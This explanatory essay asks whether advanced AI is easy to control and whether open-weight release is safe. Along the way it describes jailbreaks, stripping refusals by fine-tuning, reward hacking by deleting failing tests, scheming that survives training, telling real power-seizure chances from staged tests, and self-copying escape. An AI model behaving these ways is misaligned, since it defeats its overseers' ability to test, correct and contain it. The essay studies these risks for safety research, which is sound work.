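# Whether advanced AI is easy to control and whether open release improves safety

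## What does it mean to control an AI system or to release it openly?

Most current AI systems, including chatbots, are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the network and then decides who may have them. Controlling an AI system means getting it to do what people intend. People disagree about how hard this will be for very capable systems, and some researchers, including Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, expect it to be fairly easy. Releasing a system openly means publishing its weights for anyone to download. Much of the software industry now maintains that this makes the world safer, while others think it is safer for developers to keep the weights private. The two disputes are connected because a model that is easy to control is easy for anyone with its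 weights to control, including people the developer would never have accepted as customers.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that impersonates a bank and tricks the reader into giving up a password. The developer wants the chatbot to decline.

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous collection of text. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. Gradient descent then computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly that way. In symbols, *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its slope with respect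 to the weights, and η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text, including the fraudulent email, and nothing in the loss so far distinguishes harmful text from harmless text.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. The developer's staff write requests like this one, attach the reply they want, here a refusal, and run gradient descent again. In a hypothetical case where the pretrained network gave the refusal a probability of 2%, the loss was about 3.9. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1. The network then refuses because training has slightly changed the same weights that produce grammatical English, not because a programmer has added a rule against fraud.

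Staff cannot write an example reply to every prompt, so developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)); a two-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies score higher, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started from. This procedure raises predicted approval, which is close to what the developer wants but not identical to it.

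The training examples may never have included the same request in Welsh, as a scene in a film script, or spread over ten innocent-looking messages. How the chatbot behaves in those cases depends on how its training generalises, and most of the argument about control is about this generalisation. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and the user can steer the chatbot only through the text of the conversation. Someone who has the weights can continue training the chatbot, using the same procedure that raised refusal to 90% to lower it again.

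### Control, alignment and robustness

Suppose a chatbot is trained to refuse requests for fraudulent emails, but writes one when a user claims to be teaching bank staff to recognise fraud. Such a prompt, which gets round a trained refusal, is called a jailbreak. Pope argued in 2023 that jailbreaks are not evidence that AI is uncontrollable, because users and developers both control the model, at different moments. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), writing that the developer had failed and the attacker had succeeded. Both descriptions fit the same event. The developer lost control and the user gained it, so much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies whose control is meant.

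Alignment is a narrower idea. An aligned system tries to do what its developer or user intends, even in situations its training did not cover. Robustness means keeping to the intended behaviour when somebody deliberately tries to disrupt it. Belrose relies heavily on this distinction, arguing that an honest assistant who falls for a con artist is still honest, and that a jailbroken chatbot may likewise still be aligned. That seems right as far as it goes, but Marks reasonably replied that some jailbreaks may work because the model retains tendencies from pretraining, such as continuing any text the way the web would, and that removing unwanted tendencies is part of alignment. A system can also be robust without being aligned. A chatbot behind good filters may withstand every jailbreak and yet, with no attacker involved, delete the tests its code fails during a long programming job so that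 it can report success. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

Belrose and Pope distinguish control from alignment. In *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Samin quotes their concession that future AI might be less "controllable" in a strict sense, for instance because it thinks faster than people can supervise. They say that instilling human values in it would still be easy. Samin objects that this misstates the worry, since people mainly fear a capable system with the wrong aims, and very few fear a well-aligned one that outpaces its supervisors.

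In what follows, "control" has its everyday sense of getting an AI system to do what the person directing it intends. "AI control" is also the name of a research field that uses the word differently. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt describes the field's idea as surrounding a model with monitoring, auditing and other safeguards, so that people can get a great deal of useful work out of it and it still cannot cause a catastrophe. The safeguards have to hold even if the model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue different goals later.

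### From a private model to published weights and data

Release comes in degrees.

| What the developer shares | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read about the model, at most | Decide every use; change or delete the model |
| A hosted service | Send prompts; sometimes order fine-tuning on the host's machines | Filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, withdraw the model |
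| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect, retrain and copy the model on their own machines | Publish a newer version; enforce a licence in court |
| Weights, training data and training code | All of that, and also check what went into the model and try to rebuild it | The same as with weights alone |

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The largest step in the table is from service to download, because a developer can shut down a service but cannot recall downloaded copies.

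Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of its abilities by training a new model on its output, a practice called distillation. A 2026 open letter in favour of open weights supports distillation, and Willison (2026) called that support the letter's one surprise.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, meaning they can read and change everything inside the network, but this access doesn't come with an explanation of how the network works. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to Belrose and Pope, describes a "huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there".

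"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things. Open-source software comes as source code that a programmer can read, change and recompile. A file of weights is closer to a compiled program, because people can run and modify it but cannot see from it what it was made of. The training data and code are closer to source code, and developers often keep them private. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, some open-source developers refused to call it open source because the licence restricted certain uses and Meta had withheld much of the data. The body that defines open-source software later drafted a definition for AI. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on that body's forum, objects that the draft did not require developers to publish training data, and argues that without it nobody could have confidence in a model from an obscure source. This also matters for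 safety, because the weights alone may not reveal a hidden flaw that a developer has trained into a model.

### Where the dispute came from

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, held a debate on whether governments should pause the development of the most capable AI. Belrose argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, while chips kept improving, so ending the pause could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. Belrose's contribution also introduced the "white box" argument, which holds that gradient descent can adjust every part of a network directly, while parents and teachers can't do the same to a brain.

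Pope started from a similar premise but reached a darker conclusion. Pope argued that if AI is much easier to control than people are, governments, companies and the rich will be able to buy extremely loyal intelligence. A government could use AI to read its citizens' messages and decide whom to imprison, and Pope thought GPT-4 might already be good enough for that. At the time, Pope was becoming known as a critic of AI doom scenarios. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* records that in the same month an essay by Pope against one such scenario won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

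In November, Pope and Belrose published "AI is easy to control". According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". They extend their claim to superhuman AI, reasoning that each generation of controllable systems can help control the next.

Writing on open models had meanwhile developed separately. EleutherAI, a research group that set out to build and publish a model like GPT-3, argued in *Why release a large language model* that doing so would lead to more safety research. Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI led a large report on the risks and benefits of sharing models, and discussed it on a podcast with Filan (2023) in November, the month the Belrose and Pope essay appeared. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023), published that same month, makes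 a case for release that depends on open models continuing to trail the leading laboratories by a wide margin. Marks, who had disagreed with the optimists on control, also wrote about release. *Thoughts on open source AI* compares the issue to finding a hole in a widely used encryption scheme. Publishing the exploit immediately would get many people hacked, so security researchers usually first warn those who can repair the hole.

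By 2026, several large technology companies supported open release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta among more than a hundred signatories of the open letter. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

There is only slight evidence that Belrose and Pope belong to this second camp. Neither argues for publishing weights in their September contributions. Pope comes closest by asking for policies that prevent long-lasting, extreme gaps between the AI open to the public and the AI reserved for the wealthy, political elites and security services, but a cheap hosted service for everyone might satisfy that. Belrose was head of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside networks) at EleutherAI, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Nora Belrose* (2024),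 but EleutherAI's defence of release is the organisation's position, not necessarily Belrose's.

### How the claims relate

The optimistic case contains several claims that people often accept or reject together. One is that networks generalise sensibly, so a chatbot that has learned to refuse fraud in English will refuse it in Welsh, and a helpful assistant will not turn out to have other aims once it is powerful. Another is that simple training with examples, human comparisons and gradient descent is enough to keep even very capable systems doing what their developers intend. A third is that open release aids defence. The 2026 letter, as Willison quotes it, says that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

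None of these implies another, not even sensible generalisation and sufficient training, which look like the closest pair. A network can generalise sensibly from a bad signal. Marks points out in the comments on Byrnes that if human raters reward replies that look good over replies that are good, a network with favourable learning tendencies will still learn to look good everywhere. Conversely, simple training might be enough for networks that generalise rather badly, provided developers found each failure and trained it away before it mattered.

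Even if both claims are entirely true and every holder of a model gets exactly what they intend, the model can still be misused. A hosted chatbot refuses to help defraud the bank's customers, but a fraudster can download the weights, fine-tune the refusal away and generate ten thousand emails, each tailored to its victim. Control has worked in both cases. This is the misuse objection, and easy control strengthens it. Seth Herd, another commenter on Byrnes, expects that if many people have access to powerful AI, someone will use it destructively or make a serious mistake, probably soon, even if alignment is easy. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled attackers in cyberspace. How much weight the objection deserves depends on marginal risk, the risk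 that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. This risk cannot be calculated from a theory of how networks learn.

Even if control is hard, a particular release could still do good if the model is too weak to cause much harm and outsiders learn from it how such systems go wrong. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* takes roughly this position. There is also no guarantee that anyone would use an easy method of control. Byrnes supposes for the sake of argument that an easy technical solution exists but remains pessimistic, because some people will build ruthlessly goal-directed AI anyway, out of ambition, curiosity or bad reasoning.

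The other main objection is concentration of power, which applies mostly to restricting access. If a few companies or governments hold all the best models, they also hold the power that comes with them. If Pope is right that AI is easy to control, this is more dangerous, because a ruler could rely on AI instead of people, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. Publishing weights might spread that power, but it would also give the same obedient models to fraudsters and to governments that want to read their citizens' messages and have no model of their own.

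## Why do some researchers expect advanced AI to be easy to control?

Pope's fear of rulers with perfectly obedient AI depends on people being able to make AI obedient, and he thinks they will be. He and Belrose argue for this by comparing the control developers have over a network with the control parents, teachers and employers have over a person. A developer can read and change every number in the network, choose everything it learns from, and repeat an experiment on identical copies as often as the budget allows. Nobody can do this to a child, yet most children grow up reasonably decent.

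This is why they put the risk of extinction at only about 1%, which Byrnes considers far too low. In September 2023, Belrose had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%, and thought nearly all of it came from scenarios in which AI improves too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. She was more afraid of a worldwide pause on AI development, and put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40% if governments did manage to enforce one.

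People who accept many of the same premises can reach much higher estimates. Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's post, suggested about a 15% chance of catastrophic misalignment even if AI systems had exactly human abilities, because companies will want to run huge numbers of them at high speed. All of these figures reflect how far each person trusts a handful of arguments, and nobody calculated them.

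### Full access and one step of gradient descent

Belrose's white-box argument starts from the limits of neuroscience. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Scanners measure blood flow and electrical activity only coarsely, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Parents therefore have to influence a child from outside, through examples, praise and punishment, and a rebellious child may do the opposite of what they want. By contrast, gradient descent can adjust every connection in a neural network.

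A network with a single weight shows how this works. Its output is *w* times *x*, with *w* = 2 and *x* = 1, and the target is 0. The squared error is (2 − 0)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2(*wx* − 0)*x*, which is also 4. Because the slope is positive, decreasing *w* slightly reduces the error. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts 0.1 × 4 from the weight, which lowers *w* to 1.6 and the error to 2.56. A second step lowers *w* to 1.28 and the error to about 1.64. These updates don't require anyone to know what *w* is for. In a large model, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for billions of weights together, and gradient descent updates each weight in the same way.

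Now add a second weight, *v*, so that the output is *wx* + *vz*. Suppose *v* starts at 3, and *z* is 1 in some situation that never occurs in training and 0 otherwise. The slope with respect to *v* is 2(*wx* + *vz*)*z*, which is zero whenever *z* is zero. Training drives *w* towards 0 and the measured error disappears, but *v* is still 3. The first time *z* equals 1 after deployment, the output is 3 when it should be 0, and the error is 9. The developer could have read and changed *v* at any time, but had no reason to.

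If a tester had thought to include a case with *z* = 1 at the end of training, the slope would have been 6 and a single step would have cut *v* to 2.4. So the optimists are right that the method is powerful and improves performance, as Belrose puts it, "on any criterion we specify". In this network, though, it doesn't change behaviour that the criterion leaves out. In real networks, the same weights serve many situations, so training on one changes behaviour in others, often for the better. That improvement depends on how the network generalises, and full access to the weights doesn't guarantee it.

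### Would training remove a secret plan?

Belrose and Pope make the bolder claim, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that gradient descent "will notice" if an AI is secretly planning to kill its developers, because the circuitry behind the plot "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". "Notice" must mean that the slopes for the relevant weights are not zero, and that changing those weights to weaken the plot would lower the training error. On this reading, the claim is true of any plan that increases the network's error on its training examples.

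An idle plan probably does take capacity away from useful work. A network has a fixed number of weights, and those used for plotting don't help it translate Welsh or fix code. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient of the training error offsets it. If each step multiplied the idle weight *v* by 0.999, it would fall from 3 to about 1.1 after a thousand steps, even if nobody ever tested the situation the plan was for. Marks is more worried overall than Belrose and Pope, but he agrees with them that training by gradients makes it harder for a network to retain reasoning that does not directly help it earn reward.

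Still, even if gradient descent can dismantle a plan, it may not do so. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so each small change leading to a better-scoring reconfiguration generally has to improve the score too. If a plan takes up very little of the network, or becomes active only on rare inputs, the slope toward removing it is tiny, and random variation between batches of examples may obscure it. These obstacles are matters of degree, though, and longer training might overcome many of them.

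The argument is much weaker against a plan that improves the score. Samin, in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, imagines an agent that wants something unrelated to humans and understands that it must do well in training to get it. Its goal leads it to give excellent answers, and gradient descent will make it better at giving them. But a great many other goals would have led to the same answers, so the score puts no pressure on the goal itself. According to *Distillation of How likely is deceptive alignment*, the agent tries to seem aligned because doing so reduces how much training changes its goals and makes people more likely to deploy it. Gradient descent would tend to preserve this scheme, since removing it would make the agent's answers worse, at least at first.

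Belrose answers that gradient descent strongly tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and that plotting murder doesn't help an AI earn human approval. An AI that simply wants to be helpful doesn't need to work out that helpfulness serves some strange long-term goal. This is plausible if the helpful network and the scheming one compete from a fresh start. But the argument now rests on which networks training tends to find, rather than on access to the weights. Researchers dispute this, including whether the number of possible bad goals makes scheming likely, and the ability to edit every weight doesn't settle the dispute.

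The same problem can arise even if the AI isn't plotting. Marks asks what a model would learn if, throughout fine-tuning, a person pressed a thumbs-up button exactly when they were happy. It might come to value happy people, or pressed buttons. Suppose its enthusiasm for an action is *ah* + *bt*, where *h* is 1 if the person is happy, *t* is 1 if they press the button, and the target is 1 when both happen. Since *h* and *t* always agree, the slopes for *a* and *b* are identical, and training changes both weights by the same amount. If *a* starts at 0.1 and *b* at 0.7, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. The error is then zero, but the button has four times as much weight as the person's happiness. Marks does not claim that real training would produce this result, only that the outcome isn't obvious, since either idea is simple for a model that knows enough about the world.

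A developer can fix this by adding a case in which the button is pressed and the person is miserable, but only if somebody thinks of the case and can recognise the misery. Marks also points out that a model can form values around the button only once it knows the button exists, and that training can reward tricking the overseer only once the model is smart enough to do it well. Experiments on weaker models could therefore look fine until the problem begins.

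### Prompting, training and intervening on the internals

Pope's own comparison between people and AI covers more than gradient descent. He divides methods of control into prompting, training and cognitive interventions, and argues that developers can use a far stronger version of each on AI than anyone can use on a person.

Prompting means influencing what someone does by changing what they see or hear, so it includes threats, offers of trade and emotional appeals. A human negotiator deals with somebody who remembers earlier offers, but a developer can try a thousand approaches on an AI that remembers none of them, lie in all of them without consequences, and use the model's internals to search for the most persuasive wording. According to Oregon State University, Pope worked with the computer scientist Xiaoli Fern on how minimal changes to a film review could flip a model's classification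 of it from positive to negative, and the experience left him less apprehensive about AI. It could as easily have made him more apprehensive, because a model that changes its answer over a few words is easy to control for anyone who chooses the words, including people who write jailbreaks.

The contrast between people and AI is sharper in training. Schools and governments control a small part of what a person experiences and cannot choose what the brain learns from it, whereas a developer chooses all the data, decides what reward each action earns, and can test the result in millions of situations. Cognitive interventions act directly on thinking. Pope's example for people is getting somebody drunk to make them more agreeable. An employer cannot put electrodes into a worker's reward centres to make them more devoted to the job, but a developer can do the equivalent to a network, for instance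 by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it answers.

The same access makes research easier. After an experiment, researchers can restore the AI to its exact earlier state, so the first trial cannot affect the second, then change one thing and run it again. Pope says that spending $50 million to perfectly control one human being would be absurd, but that spending the same amount to perfectly control one AI would be worthwhile because the developer can copy the result. He expects methods of controlling AI to improve much faster than methods of controlling people. In 2023 he thought the two might already be about equally effective, noting that GPT-4 spent essentially all its time working for OpenAI without pay.

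Pope and a commenter disagreed about how far these advantages carry over to very capable systems. Pope pointed out that each OpenAI assistant, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse. The commenter replied that it would reverse when an AI became capable of reversing it, and that the features Pope lists would also help an AI to control itself. A prisoner can't perform surgery on his own brain to hide what he has been thinking, but a program that gains access to its own weights can copy and alter them. Pope answered that workers don't live in cells, so even imperfect confinement of an AI is more than an employer has over a human employee. He granted that an AI's ability to escape and copy itself counts against its controllability, but thought the other advantages outweighed it. This concession seems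 both correct and damaging to his case, because being easier to control than an employee is not much reassurance about a system that could do far more damage if control failed.

Researchers also learn less from repeated experiments if the AI can recognise them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long been pessimistic about alignment, expects that a sufficiently capable AI will find ways to distinguish a real opportunity to seize power from a staged one. He recommends imagining oneself in the AI's place and working out how to tell the difference. Wiping the AI's memory keeps it from recalling the last test, but it could still notice that something in the current one is fake.

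### Systems that keep learning

Resetting a model and testing it again is informative because its weights stay fixed between testing and use. Byrnes, however, expects the most powerful future AI to be "brain-like", by which he means a form of reinforcement learning in which one component chooses actions, another estimates how much reward will follow, and the system keeps learning as it works. When a person spends ten minutes on a hard scientific question, what the brain learns in the first five minutes is essential to its thinking in the next five, and the brain is permanently changed. If an AI works like that, even reading a newspaper would make it slightly different from the system that was tested.

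Controlling inputs is also less useful with such a system. A person lying in bed can work out something important about string theory with no change in what they see. A person can also harbour a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, which Byrnes takes as evidence that the argument about secret plans does not apply to brains. He guesses that this is because brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate of future reward when things turn out better or worse than expected, and is much cruder than gradient descent. He asked Belrose and Pope only to say plainly that their essay would not apply if the most powerful AI came from a meaningfully different kind of training, and left them free to write a new essay about that kind.

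Belrose refused, replying that the arguments do not depend on AI resembling a language model and hold wherever developers use some kind of white-box optimiser rather than rewards and punishments. She said that researchers can let the AI learn for a while in different environments during testing and see what happens. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or roll it back to an earlier state. She argued that if continual learning makes a system unstable, its capabilities will suffer as well as its alignment, so she wanted a specific argument that alignment would suffer more and that nobody would notice. She also asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so.

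Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, also thought Byrnes had overstated the point about the newspaper. Sotala argued that if researchers had observed him for a year, with access to his thoughts and the power to reset his memory, one breakfast would not make all their predictions worthless. He added that realising how much AI might transform the world had not changed how he brushed his teeth. Byrnes replied that the relevant question was whether someone's values can change over several years. He expects demand for AI generalists that, like a company founder, learn whatever a job turns out to require. Such jobs would involve combinations of knowledge too unusual for anyone to have tested in advance, which might include rural Florida zoning law, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness.

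Belrose is right on the narrow point that learning does not by itself make a test worthless. Byrnes's version, in which the system keeps learning for years, is harder to answer. A test of such a system covers only the environments the testers chose, and only for as long as the test lasted. A change in values also need not damage performance. In the thumbs-up example, *a* and *b* could swap values without affecting the error, as long as their sum stayed at 1. An AI whose values drifted in that way would still do its job well, so its employers would see no sign of the change.

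### What human upbringing shows

Belrose also finds encouragement in biology. The brain's innate reward system directly strengthens some circuits and weakens others, which she considers a crude form of white-box control. Its reward signals must be simple enough to fit in the genome and are easy to trick, yet they reliably give people empathy for their friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. An anthropologist observing humans 100,000 years ago could have predicted that these motives would last. Developers now train AI with reward models far too large to fit in a genome. For AI, Belrose and Pope write, "we are the innate reward system", so an AI should end up with the obvious values, those an observer would say it was displaying during training.

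The essay also claims that children learn good behaviour from the crude methods available to parents. Byrnes thinks these are two different explanations. Either evolved drives make children want to fit in and be kind, or parents shape them with rewards and punishments. He favours the drives, and gives parents almost no credit for a child's kindness. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would come to a few hundred lines of pseudocode, but asks, "Who cares if there's a simple solution, when we don't know what it is?" Sotala suggested that it matters because simple drives should be easier to find by experiment.

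The two reward systems also reward different things. RLHF trains a model on the preferences of human adults, which come from both innate drives and a lifetime of learning. Byrnes gives the example of laughter. The innate drive behind it probably involves hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and has little resemblance to an adult's sense of humour. RLHF captures something of that sense of humour. Byrnes says he might even agree that it does so very well, but the reliability of human drives is not evidence that it does.

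Belrose replied that the line about the innate reward system only means that developers update the AI's circuits directly. The line is true in that sense. But if brains and chatbots have only direct updating in common, the human case no longer indicates which values the updating will produce.

Several other critics think that human decency depends on conditions an AI will not share. Herd cites sociopaths who had a normal upbringing as evidence that innate drives matter, and doubts that drives tuned to ordinary human life would work in a very different training regime. Marks suspects that people learn to value cooperation because they grow up among others about as capable as themselves. By analogy, AI systems that deal mostly with each other would come to care about each other, but not necessarily about us. Samin imagines raising an alien child born to love sorting pebbles, and says rewards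 might teach it our language without making it want to stop sorting.

The human evidence shows that simple rewards can produce motives that remain stable across very different cultures, and anyone who claims that a learning system's values must be random has to explain this. But Belrose's list of these motives includes revenge, so motives can be stable and predictable without being the ones a developer would choose.

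Belrose and Pope also argue that human values are easy to learn. Almost everyone in a society understands its values, and children pick them up within a few years, so they reason that the values cannot be very complicated. Soares accepts that an AI will be able to work out what people want, but says the hard part is getting it to care. Pope complained that this missed his point, which was about the order of events. Because human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, he expects training to produce an aligned AI before it produces one capable of destroying civilisation. That would answer Soares's objection if it were right, but it depends on training connecting the network's decisions to human values rather than to the thumbs-up button, which is also easy to learn.

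### Having the weights and understanding them

Byrnes wishes everyone would stop using the terms "white box" and "black box", since different fields use them differently, and proposes two facts that both camps should accept. The first is that a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably outputs "apple" rather than "banana" after a certain prompt might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that reliably pitches left in thin air can probably find the reason quickly. The second is that anyone with a language model can view all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do with a mouse's brain. Byrnes does not think either fact justifies optimism or pessimism without further argument.

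Soares agrees that having the weights is a reason for hope, and that researchers could eventually learn enough from them to align AI, but he worries that they would learn how to make AI more capable first. Someone who begins to understand how a network works will probably first see where it is inefficient, for example where it does the same work twice. Fixing this produces a more capable network, perhaps with a new architecture, well before anyone understands how to give it the right goals. To reach alignment this way, people would have to stop improving capabilities just as improving them became easier and cheaper. Soares also expects the first theory of how an AI thinks to fail when the AI becomes much more capable, as Newtonian mechanics fails at very high energies. Physicists could replace Newton's theory after it failed, but people might not survive the failure of a theory of AI.

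Belrose also considers alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", but unlike Soares, she sees this as one reason to oppose a pause. Both could be right, in which case neither pausing nor continuing is safe. They disagree mostly about how much warning to expect. If AI improves gradually, each failed theory does bearable harm and researchers can try again, but Soares thinks one of the failures will come when the AI can already overpower people.

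Pope replied irritably to Soares that the white-box argument has almost nothing to do with understanding a network's internals. He meant that optimisers which act directly on the weights control a system better than methods that work from outside, even if the person using them has no idea how the system works. The one-weight example supports this version of the argument, and Soares's point about ordering does not affect it. But a developer who does not understand the network can measure only what it does, and must again rely on tests and human judgement to choose what gradient descent will improve. Understanding the network would let them measure what it is aiming at, including in situations that have not come up yet, and so find *v* without having to guess *z*.

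Interpretability research had narrowed this gap somewhat by 2026, but not enough to supply such a measurement reliably. In 2023, Sotala thought researchers might have a fairly rigorous theory for questions like the one about apples and bananas in less than a decade. Another commenter on Byrnes suggested tracing an answer to the training examples responsible for it, which could explain the answer satisfactorily without an account of every circuit. Greenblatt pointed to work of this kind by Anthropic, which found that stories about AI and discussions of AI safety were among the influential training examples for a model's answers on topics such as power-seeking. The work did not show that such texts were the main cause of power-seeking. Tracing an answer to its sources is useful, but it is still some way from predicting what a model will do next.

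A lie detector would be the most relevant tool for uncovering secret plans. Researchers can record a network's internal activity while it makes honest and dishonest statements, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues for methods that use a model's internal representations because monitoring from outside has structural limitations. It calls deception a core challenge for alignment and warns that without reliable detection, evaluations cannot be trusted to reveal a model's true dispositions. But a probe has to learn from examples, and the easiest to collect are lies that researchers told the model to tell. A model lying for its own reasons might produce different internal activity, and researchers who have never caught a model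 doing this have no recording of it for comparison.

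## Do neural networks generalise from their training as people intend?

Since nobody can yet reliably tell what a network's aims are, developers have to predict how it will behave in new situations from its past behaviour. Optimists expect these predictions to be mostly right because they think a model trained on a limited set of examples of good behaviour learns the rule a sensible person would infer from them. For example, somebody who reads fifty refusals to write fraudulent emails concludes that the writer won't help with fraud. Even if all fifty requests mention a bank, no sensible reader concludes that the writer is following a rule against the word "bank", although that rule fits the refusals equally well.

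Belrose thinks that whether an AI has a goal depends only on how it generalises. One objection to her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* was that training might get an AI to play a nicer character without making it internalise the character's goals. She replied in the discussion under the essay that internalising a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, which makes it "a generalization problem". She prefers this definition because researchers can measure generalisation, at least in principle. She is also reassured by the tendency of networks to learn simple functions, roughly those whose output changes slowly as the input changes. For example, a network that fits fifty points tends to draw a smooth curve through them rather than one that swings wildly in between. Belrose saw no reason to expect this tendency to favour deception.

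Her definition is useful because it turns a dispute about what an AI really wants into one that experiments can partly settle. They can't settle it fully because the new situations include some in which the AI could do great damage and nobody could stop it, and testers can't safely create those. We also can't use smoothness to choose between two rules that are both smooth.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

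Some early evidence from chatbots was encouraging. Developers fine-tuned language models on example instructions, mostly in English, and found that the models also followed instructions in other languages and for tasks not covered by the examples. A model that followed instructions in English but merely continued the text in French would have fitted the English examples just as well. Pretraining had presumably already linked French requests to their English equivalents, so fine-tuning in English also changed how the models responded to French. However, the people who wrote those examples could tell good replies from bad ones, which they often couldn't do for a system much more capable than themselves.

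At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation by having a small model teach a large one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of questions, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

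(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only about as good as GPT-2. The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. This raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, but recovery could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost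 never more than 20%.

The language results are evidence for sensible generalisation, because training pushed the students to copy their teachers, yet the students outperformed them. Larger students reproduced fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model can already do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is.

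Students did pick up some of their teachers' errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise warns against training the student for too long, and attributes the limits mainly to the teacher's quality and the training objective.

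Of the three tasks, predicting preferences is the most relevant to control, because RLHF uses such a predictor in place of human judgement. Results on this task were poor, so Burns and colleagues expect RLHF to scale badly to superhuman models without further work. They also warn that their better results may be too optimistic. The students had read human-level answers during pretraining, whereas the web contains no superhuman answers for future models to learn from. Future models will also know a great deal about how people think, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's.

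This bears on Belrose and Pope's hope that each generation of controllable AI will help control the next. In the comments on Byrnes, Greenblatt agreed that this works if every generation can ensure that its successor is aligned in a fairly strong sense, but not if it can only contain the successor and get useful work out of it. Marks called this probably his biggest disagreement with the optimists, and asked for an argument beyond a feeling that step-by-step improvement should work. Burns and colleagues tested a version of the idea by passing labels up through two models of intermediate size. This helped considerably in chess, slightly on the language tasks in preliminary tests, and not at all in predicting preferences.

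### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on many different levels in which the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies expertly, but usually went past the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the full reward throughout training.

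Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. A skilful agent with the wrong goal can do far more harm than one that loses its skills in a new setting, which mostly acts incompetently.

A success rate alone can hide the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, just by running into it. The agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters may explain the small difference.

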